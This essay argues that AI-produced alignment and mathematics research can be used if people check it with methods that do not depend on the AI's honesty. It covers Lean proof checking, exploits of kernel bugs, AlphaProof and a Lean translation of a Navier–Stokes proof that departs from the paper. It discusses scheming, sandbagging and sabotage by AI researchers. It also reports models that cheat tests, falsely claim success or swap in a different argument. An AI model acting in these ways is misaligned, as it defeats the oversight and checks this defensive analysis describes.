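# Trusting AI alignment results through independent verification instead of trusting the AI

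## The case for checking the research without trusting the researcher

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Its researchers run experiments on language models, prove theorems, build tools for inspecting a model's internal computations, and argue about which dangers to expect. AI systems now do some of this research, and several plans depend on AI eventually doing most of it. Independent verification would let people use that research without first settling whether the AI is trustworthy, because they would test the results with methods that work the same way whether or not the AI is honest.

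### The regress

In 2023 the AI company OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans. The team planned to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then have it work on aligning superintelligence. In the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, who co-led the team, told the host, Daniel Filan, that the team first had to align the automated researcher and know whether it could trust the result. A capable system might slant the techniques it presents so that people who adopt them give it more power. Filan also questioned what would remain for such a system to solve if people could already align it, since it would have to be creative, able to plan and good at thinking about misalignment.

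People cannot rely on an AI's alignment research until they know that the AI is aligned, and establishing that is itself alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes the plan to automate alignment research as a sequence of agents. Agent 0 helps researchers gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The plan has the structure of a proof by induction. Its base case is that Agent 0 is not scheming, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the sequence.

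Leike proposed a smaller goal, an "alignment MVP" (after "minimum viable product"), which is a system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research on its more capable successors. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the goal as AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. He also distinguishes it from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, people can still evaluate the work, and this can partly make up for their lack of confidence in the system.

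Carlsmith denies that any of this is circular. Just as people may be able to build an AI that does physics without first doing a great deal of physics themselves, they may be able to build one that does the most abstract kinds of alignment research without first doing much of it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists can check an AI's physics with experiments. The reply works for alignment only to the extent that researchers have a comparable way to check an AI's alignment work.

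### An argument in three premises

The proposed escape from the regress runs as follows.

1. People can check some outputs of alignment research.
2. The check does not depend on the honesty of whoever produced the output.
3. Outputs of this kind are enough to make progress on alignment.

If all three hold, people can make progress on alignment using AI systems they do not trust. This avoids the regress, because no step requires them to judge the AI's motives.

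An objection to Premise 1 is that the most important outputs are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues this at length. A shorter note by a member of the same institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, attributes part of the difficulty to a possible shortage of tasks whose outcomes are safe to observe. An engineer can test whether a new model writes better code by letting it write code. The equivalent test of alignment would be to give a possibly misaligned system the means to do serious harm and see what it does.

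The possibility of scheming casts doubt on premise 2. Carlsmith points out that scientists' good record of judging one another's work comes from fields that rarely faced deliberate sabotage, and a check that catches honest errors may fail against an author who has studied the check.

The plausibility of premise 3 depends on what counts as progress. Carlsmith would reject its strongest form because he expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need conceptual research, which experiments and formal methods do little to evaluate. He defends a weaker version, in which major conceptual advances of that sort are probably unnecessary for an alignment MVP, and a large volume of checkable experimental work could improve people's methods for evaluating the rest. In his earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he calls building outward from what people can verify "epistemic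 bootstrapping". Bowkis and colleagues dispute even the weaker version, arguing that if every individual result were correct, people could still combine the results into a badly overconfident judgement that a system is safe.

### Producer, verifier and trusted base

A few terms make premise 2 precise. The producer is the AI system (or person) whose output is being checked. The verifier is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects that output. A verifier is sound if it rejects every false output and complete if it accepts every true one. Both properties matter, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly to justify believing the verdict, no matter how untrustworthy the producer is.

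Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051 could try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and would fail 22 times before reaching 83, which divides 8051 exactly. If a producer supplies the pair 83 and 97, the verifier only has to multiply them, see that the product is 8051, and accept. The product is the same whether the producer searched for, guessed or copied the answer, and whether they meant to help or mislead. The procedure is sound because no pair with a different product passes, and complete because every correct pair does. Its trusted base includes the arithmetic and the verifier's own record of the number to be factored, but not the producer.

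*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) uses the same arrangement in a framework for checking AI-produced research. An untrusted program finds a proof or certificate, and a small trusted checker verifies it. An error in the untrusted program can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

The arithmetic also shows how little a single check covers. Multiplying 83 by 97 does not establish that 83 and 97 are prime, which needs a separate check. If the producer instead reports, correctly, that 8053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, the verifier has no pair to multiply. The verifier must divide by each of the 24 primes up to 89 or ask for another kind of certificate. Many safety findings are negative in this way, as when a team reports that it searched a model for dangerous behaviour and found none.

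A producer could also know the factors of 8051 and claim to have failed to find them. Soundness and completeness concern the outputs that reach the verifier, so a verifier with both properties still can't obtain an answer that the producer withholds. Carlsmith treats this withholding, known as sandbagging, as a separate problem from sabotage, with its own countermeasures. Sandbagging threatens premise 3 more than premise 2, because everything people receive might be correct and still fall well short of what the system could have given them.

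### Claim, artefact and verdict

In the factoring example, what is asserted and what is checked are nearly identical. In research they usually differ, and Eigner and colleagues show where by separating three objects. The claim is what the author asserts, in words or formulas. The artefact is what someone runs or checks, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is the result the tool returns for the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

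A reliable tool's verdict on an artefact can be trusted, but it doesn't show that the artefact matches the paper's claim. If a script analyses a different subset of the data from the one the paper describes, its output can be correct for that subset without supporting the claim.

They illustrate this with a small test of their own. One claim they tested was that the largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Before running any software, their procedure split the claim into two readings, one where 0.37 is exact and one where it is rounded. Two of the three programs refuted the first reading and proved the second, while the third was inconclusive on both. The refutation and the proof were both correct, but none of the programs could determine which reading the claim's author intended.

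An alignment experiment has the same structure, but there are more ways for the artefact to fall short of the claim. Suppose a producer claims that a training method makes models more honest. The artefact is a script that scores a model's answers to a list of questions, and the verdict is that the score went up. Anyone with the script and the model can confirm the score, but rerunning the script can't show whether the questions measure honesty.

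### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader of a new string theory textbook can evaluate the output by working through its claims, or the process by asking about the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two, often without the evaluator noticing.

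In his example, a detective hears a suspect, Bob, give a detailed and consistent alibi, and believes it, apparently because of the story alone. But the detail counts as evidence only because Bob probably could not invent so much of it without a slip. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an employer who reviews code. The review may catch every innocent bug and miss the ones an employee has hidden on purpose, so the employer also needs some reason to think the employee is not hiding any.

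Checking the output does not by itself remove the need to trust its producer. Suppose a review catches 95% of the bugs that honest programmers write by accident. That rate would not apply to a saboteur, who would choose from the 5% it misses. Checking a factorization by multiplying the factors is different because it rejects every wrong pair, even one picked by an adversary with unlimited time. Premise 2 is true of checks that reject every wrong answer. For other checks, it is true to a degree that depends on how capable the producer is and how hard it tries to get past them.

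People can often fall back on evidence about how a human colleague works, since they have reason to believe the colleague is mostly trying to do good work. There is less evidence of this kind for AI systems, and some of it is unfavourable. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* lists comparable faults in earlier models, though he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Even without scheming, these faults are enough to make an AI's own summary of its results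 poor evidence for them.

Process-focused evaluation is still useful when people have no good way to check the output. Carlsmith suggests testing how a system generalises by training it on the easiest grade of physics problems and seeing whether it does well on the next grade up. The result is evidence about how it would do on problems too hard for people to mark. He adds that this fails if the system deliberately manipulates the evidence, which is when people would most like to stop relying on trust.

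### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The share of alignment research that premise 1 covers depends on the kinds of tasks the research involves. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Fuzziness alone does little to prevent checking. For example, people can reliably recognise a picture of a bus even though they cannot state exactly what makes it one.

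Verification is harder on what the same paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. In the terms used above, the human is an unsound verifier, and training on human approval can teach a system to exploit the human's systematic errors. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could wait for the correction, but people might deploy an AI system that was mistakenly judged safe before any correction arrives.

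Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental alignment research, which he compares to biology or physics. Researchers can run experiments at computer speed and can inspect and alter any part of a model, and people have a good record of evaluating this type of work. The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Whether someone ran an experiment properly often has a fairly clear answer, but Bowkis and colleagues focus mostly on what the result implies about a more capable model in an untested situation, which is harder to judge. They also note that work that looks clear-cut from outside contains many small judgement calls. For example, an agent that runs automated red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the findings.

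### What independence requires

Each of those small decisions gives the producer some influence over the verdict. A check is independent in the sense of premise 2 only if the producer does not write the test, control the data or choose which results other people see.

A producer that writes its own test can write one that its output passes, or can replace the claim with a similar but easier one. Eigner and colleagues therefore freeze the list of claims before any tool runs. Each tool's version of a claim must come directly from the frozen wording, never from another tool's code. Otherwise, one misreading would spread to all the tools and their agreement would mean nothing. The auditor, who may also be an AI, sees the claims, the source and the final artefacts, but not the builders' reasoning.

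Whoever controls the data can spoil a well-designed test. If a system has trained on the test questions, a high score may reflect memory. Leike similarly told Filan that some methods of gathering evidence about a system, such as inspecting a model's internals, should stay out of training. Otherwise, training could select systems for passing them, and the results would no longer be an independent signal. Information about a test can also leak by accident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves an evaluation under the file name "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

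Selective reporting is harder to spot, because every piece of the work can pass inspection. Suppose a producer tries twenty training methods, none of which has any effect, and compares each with a baseline using an independent test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the producer submits only that result, a verifier who reruns the analysis on the same data will get the same favourable number. Only a full record, kept by a system the producer cannot edit, would reveal the other nineteen runs. The framework of Eigner and colleagues keeps failed runs in the record for a similar reason, and its statistical version locks all the code before the first result appears.

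Their own implementation does not meet the standard. One AI system writes the formulations for all the tools, the literal read-back of each artefact and the audit. They acknowledge that it can therefore make the same misreading every time, and suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer. They have tried the tool layer on two short claims, without running the audit. They have not measured how often the procedure catches a mismatch that a careful human reader would find.

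## Machine-checked proofs from an untrusted prover

A proof assistant is a program that takes a theorem and a proof in a formal language and checks that every step follows. It allows a small trusted check to verify an untrusted producer's work in most of mathematics, whereas multiplying two factors verifies only one kind of claim. Recent AI provers mostly use a proof assistant called Lean, together with Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics already formalised in Lean.

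### How Lean accepts a proof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a one-line proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". As a complete Lean theorem it reads:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" holds, then "Q and P" holds. The second line is the proof term, a piece of data that encodes the whole argument. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". This proof is a function that takes a proof of "P and Q", which consists of a proof of P (hp) and a proof of Q (hq), and returns the same pair in reverse order.

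Lean's front end fills in the details that the author left out and passes the statement and the full term to the kernel, the small program that decides whether to accept the proof. The kernel works out the term's type from its parts. Because hq proves Q and hp proves P, the pair ⟨hq, hp⟩ has the type Q ∧ P, so the function turns any proof of P ∧ Q into a proof of Q ∧ P. The term's type therefore matches the statement in the first line, and the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had forgotten to swap the pair, the types would differ and Lean would reject the proof.

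People rarely write the term for a harder theorem by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that build the term. For example, the tactics `intro P Q h; simp [h]` prove the same theorem. A tactic can be a complicated program with bugs, but the kernel checks the term it produces, so an accidental bug normally leads to a failed proof and not to a false theorem. The kernel checks an AI prover's output in the same way. The AI can search for days by any method, and the final check takes comparatively little computation. On Lean's Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers, the official kernel rechecks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time.

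Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: one makes equivalent propositions equal, one lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty type, and one makes related elements equal when a construction groups them together. Users can add more, but a false axiom can make false statements provable. *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, gives an example in which a false axiom leads to a one-line proof that 2 = 5. The kernel accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

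An author writes the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and Lean fills the gap with a special axiom that can prove anything. This is convenient in drafts but dangerous in finished work, because the gap may be in a lemma far from the main theorem. Lean's editor puts a blue double tick beside a theorem when its own proof is complete, even if that proof depends on an unfinished lemma. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom the theorem relies on, directly or through other results.

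### What still has to work

For everyday use, the ticks and the list of axioms are enough, because the author is trying to write a valid proof. An AI-generated proof needs stricter handling. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it, so a hostile file could change how Lean interprets the theorem, or compromise the computer, before the kernel has checked anything.

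Their recommended defence is a tool called comparator. Someone other than the producer writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can access, and exports the proof term. It then replays the term through the kernel outside the sandbox and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. The producer controls only the proof, which provides the independence that premise 2 requires.

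After that procedure, the trusted base contains:

- the statement in the trusted file, including the definitions it uses;
- Lean's logic and the three standard axioms;
- the kernel, as actually programmed;
- comparator and its sandbox;
- the hardware, the operating system and the compiler that produced the checking programs.

Some proofs also require trusting Lean's compiler. For example, a user can prove that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500 by having Lean compile the sum, run it and accept the answer. This is fast, but the theorem then depends on far more code than the kernel, and Lean marks that dependence with an additional axiom. Comparator cannot check such proofs.

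A second checker, written independently, reduces the reliance on any one kernel. Lean's *Comparator* documentation now lists this as an option, with a checker called nanoda. If both checkers must accept a proof, a bug in only one cannot let a false theorem through. A poor second checker may reject valid proofs, but it cannot cause a proof to be accepted that the first would have rejected. In late November 2026 the Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite, but nine other checkers accepted at least one.

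Checking a proof with a second program helps only if the two programs have different bugs. The checker lean4lean is a translation of the official kernel into Lean, so it probably shares some of the original's faults, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page.

### The summer of kernel bugs

In 2026 people began using AI models to look for faults in the trusted base, and they found several. Patrick Hulin found one in the kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix on 22 July, a malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the fault to prove anything, but comparator was unaffected.

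Ramana Kumar found a more serious bug. The kernel skipped a check on certain complicated type definitions, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that an attacker could exploit the gap even through comparator. Kumar demonstrated this with a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof also passed nanoda, which did not have the kernel's bug, by exploiting a different bug in the version he used.

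The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed one bug in Lean's kernel and a different one in the checker nanoda. nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the kernel's. The usual argument for a second checker is that the two will rarely fail on the same input. This holds for accidental errors, but an adversary who knows a bug in each can write one proof that triggers both. Kumar thought the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model involved had seen the report about nanoda.

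In another case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find a fault in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. The second checker, nanoda, caught both, according to the Lean Language Reference.

Even a sound kernel does not protect a reader who looks for confirmation in the wrong place. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's blue ticks beside it (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The flaw that allowed this was in a text-handling function outside the kernel.

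Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz episode, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, as Lean has. A kernel check is therefore not guaranteed to reject every wrong answer. The logic is sound, as far as anyone knows, but a program that implements it may have undiscovered bugs. Kernel checking still has an advantage over other kinds of review. The trusted base is small, public and the same for every theorem, so each repair protects all later results, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired version.

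### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, built by Google DeepMind, is an example of a capable prover that nobody needs to trust. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current state of a proof (the facts available and the goals that remain), suggests tactics to try and estimates how many steps are left. A search program applies these tactics in Lean to produce new states and concentrates on the most promising branches. DeepMind adapted the method from AlphaZero, its system for chess, shogi and Go.

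DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples of individual steps in Mathlib's human proofs. The third and main stage was reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. This required far more problems than people had formalised, so Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model made several translations of each problem, producing some 80 million formal statements. For each attempt, AlphaProof received one of these statements and a random instruction to prove or disprove it.

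The reward was −1 for every tactic, which favours short proofs, but the network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean's kernel had verified, and the system discarded failed attempts. Unlike a human judge, the kernel had almost no errors that the network could exploit.

DeepMind's training environment was more permissive than Lean itself. To test one tactic at a time, it temporarily closed the remaining goals with a hidden axiom that worked much like `sorry`. A prover that learned to use this axiom directly could have "proved" anything. DeepMind kept the axiom private to discourage this, then checked every finished proof in standard Lean and confirmed that it relied only on the three ordinary axioms. Because of this final check, neither the environment nor the network had to be trusted.

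In July 2024 DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for the best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, which earns a silver medal and is one point short of gold. AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, far longer than the contestants had, and trained further on variants of the problem during that time.

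Human experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean as soon as the organisers released them. By the end of the first day, they had still not managed to formalise one of the combinatorics problems. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof later solved. The official attempt still used the human translations, so people supplied the part of the trusted base that no kernel can check.

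Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof (e.g. "find all functions such that..."). For these, another Gemini model proposed 500 answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest, and then tried to fully prove the remaining candidates. Nobody had to assess Gemini's reasoning, because a wrong answer has no valid proof.

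### Formal provers in 2026

Provers have improved since the 2024 result. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam exam, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates, and finished eight within the time allowed. On PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems in Lean, AlphaProof with its largest computing budget had solved 56% of a held-out set of 189. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that by August 2026 a rival had solved all 672 problems in the collection, at an average of about six hours and $74 each.

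These are the companies' own accounts, but they require less trust than most such claims because anyone who has a published proof can rerun the check. The kernel does not confirm the price, the running time or whether the system worked without human help. Lean's leaderboard for AI provers uses comparator to verify every submission. Its problems are harder, though usually not open. In early September 2026, Lean listed Axiom's prover first, with 264 problems solved.

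DeepMind's team had named research mathematics as the next challenge, because it requires new concepts as well as solutions to set problems. By autumn 2026 AI companies were publishing formal proofs of research results. Cook (2026) noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released a Lean version alongside its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI published 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, but Eigner and colleagues report that only about 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations. Readers have to check the remaining arguments some other way or trust whoever produced them.

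### Good enough to train on, wrong to announce

On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, DeepMind's translator chose a correct translation only 60% of the time, and only a third of the time in combinatorics. These errors did little harm to AlphaProof's training, because the network can learn from a valid proof or disproof of a formal statement even if the statement doesn't match the original problem. Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n. If the translator writes "odd" by mistake, AlphaProof can disprove the new statement with n = 0. If the translator instead writes n + n in place of n² + n, AlphaProof can prove the new statement.

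Now suppose someone announces the proof about n + n as a solution to the textbook problem. The kernel's verdict is still correct, but the announcement is false.

The mistake can be much harder to see than a missing exponent. DeepMind found that some problems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, had contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could get credit for these problems without doing any of the intended mathematics. DeepMind corrected the benchmark before using it.

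During development, AlphaProof's team also had a partial test for mistranslation. Experts had already written reliable Lean versions of some problems, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the machine's translation was equivalent to the expert's. Lean could then check that proof. But the method needs a trusted translation to compare against, and someone with a new result usually does not have one.

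## Whether the proved statement is the one that was meant

In autumn 2026, researchers compared the formal and written versions of an AI's proof about a famous problem in fluid flow and found that they differ. This comparison is harder for claims about AI safety because they often lack an agreed formal statement.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The official description asks for a proof of any one of four statements, A to D. Under A and B, smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, while under C and D, a flow can break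 down while a smooth outside force acts on it.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. Its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inward and grows longer and thinner. The vortex speeds up without limit, but it shrinks as it does, so its energy stays finite.

The proof came from a group of AI agents, about 10,000 working at once, that all ran on an unreleased model. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had released, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem, too many for anyone to judge the proof by reading them.

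The official statement requires the force to be smooth. Without that condition, anyone could pick a flow whose speed becomes infinite, calculate the force the equations need to produce it, and declare the problem solved, although that force would generally become infinite too. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa used a much subtler method that combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that their combined force still was not smooth enough for the prize problem. If OpenAI's Lean statement had left out this condition, the kernel would have accepted a proof of a far easier theorem.

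Most mathematicians who commented believed the result. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the Lean code compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. Quanta Magazine adds the usual condition that people must still confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove.

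### The paper and the code

OpenAI published the proof as Lean code and as a 166-page paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the two and concluded that the code is not a faithful translation of the paper.

People often treat two different tasks as one. In the first, someone has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and an AI looks for any proof that Lean's kernel will accept. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text into Lean, including its definitions and arguments, without changing what they mean. A system can succeed at the first task and fail at the second.

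A school-level theorem illustrates the difference between verifying a theorem and verifying a user's argument for it. The theorem states that if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. GPT-6 Astra was asked to write a flawed proof of this in Lean. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that instead uses the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative for x ≥ −1. The theorem is true and now has a machine-checked proof, but the argument that the user submitted is still wrong.

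The Navier–Stokes mismatches are subtler. One of them is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F for smooth, repeating functions of two variables. N takes the derivative in a fixed direction, F is known, and φ is the unknown. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper and the Lean code then bound φ as follows, where C and K are constants that may depend on m:

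- paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. Both proofs split F into waves, each labelled by a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers, and then add up a series over k. Solving for φ can enlarge the wave at frequency k by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while each extra bounded derivative of F shrinks it by about the same factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³ after solving for φ, and in two dimensions the sum of these is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a series with fourth powers, so it needs a fifth derivative.

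The second mismatch is in a step of the argument that any two solutions of the constructed problem have the same velocity. The overall proof needs this result because statement C rules out every well-behaved solution, and finding one solution that breaks down does not rule out a well-behaved one. At this step the paper bounds a pressure term using a local measure of the velocity. The Lean bound also involves how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses a version that is easier to prove. The AI may have done this because a paper can cite a theorem without proving it, but a Lean proof can only use results that someone has formalised.

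Bastounis and colleagues blame how people set up these systems. The AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that loop rewards it for keeping the original argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, Lean will reject a faithful translation, so the AI can succeed only by finding a different argument.

None of this shows that OpenAI's theorem is false. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the study, thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

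If so, how much the mismatch matters depends on what a reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether statement C is true can rely on the code, once people have checked the code's main statement. But the code discussed in the study proves only the five-derivative bound, so anyone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in their own work needs the paper's argument, which still has to go through ordinary peer review.

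### Translations that no program can check

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that the problem has no general solution. Their example uses a polynomial p in the variables n and x₁, …, xₖ, with whole-number coefficients. A textbook defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then defines r = 1/(n* + 1) and contains the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

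The identity is trivial, but the remark assumes that n* exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. In Lean, though, the standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n* equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean's kernel correctly accepts the theorem, even though r is undefined in the textbook.

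No program can always tell whether n* exists when the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n. The proof uses the known result that, for any program, there is a polynomial that has a solution at n exactly when the program halts on input n. So n* exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding this for every program is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program halts on a given input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would fail. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition produces versions of the problem with no upper limit on their difficulty.

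The theorem applies only to a translator that has to give a correct answer for every possible text. It does not rule out checking a particular text, as the case of x₁ + x₂ − n shows. A translator could also decline to answer, or treat the existence of n* as a separate claim that needs its own proof.

Eigner and colleagues take the result as a reason to keep a human in the process. That makes sense when a sentence is ambiguous, because its author can say which reading they meant. But an author who does not know whether n* exists has no better way to find out than a program does.

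For now, ordinary mistranslation is a bigger practical problem than undecidability. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Members of the Lean community then read the translations. Jack McCarthy reported that the project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but he could not find a single formalisation without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the project had proved only results already in Mathlib in its algebraic geometry folder. Bastounis and colleagues, who relate the episode, note that Meta's project had checked its translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems.

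### Auditing the translation

Eigner and colleagues propose a fidelity audit to organise this kind of reading. They call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim with the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, including every quantitative detail, and if everything the claim names exists. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's route. Statement-faithfulness is enough for someone who wants to know whether a result is true, but someone who wants to know whether their own proof works needs both.

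One way an auditor looks for mismatches is to change one part of the claim and rerun the check. In the cubic example, the auditor could change the condition x ≥ −1 to x ≥ −2. The new claim is false, since p(−2) = −9, so the check should fail. If it still passed, the artefact would not be using the condition, which would suggest that its formal statement differs from the claim. The auditor also looks for known traps, such as Lean's default value for the smallest element of an empty set.

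Each claim then receives one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. By these definitions, the four-derivative bound in OpenAI's paper would count as "statement changed", because the corresponding Lean theorem has a different number. The main theorem would count as "proof changed" if its Lean statement matches the official one. Verdicts on each claim are more useful than a single "verified" label for the whole paper, because readers can see which parts they can build on.

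A person decides what to do about each mismatch, and "undecided" is an acceptable final answer. The scheme does not guarantee a faithful translation, because translating the Lean code back into English, for example, can also go wrong.

A large release would require many such audits. For every result with a Lean proof, readers still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. The size of OpenAI's October 2026 collection is uncertain. Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts in 372 families, a headline in The Next Web gave 722, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* refers to 706 significant results. According to the repository, some of the unformalised results could have problems.

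OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is public, people outside the committee cannot check the company's claim.

### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

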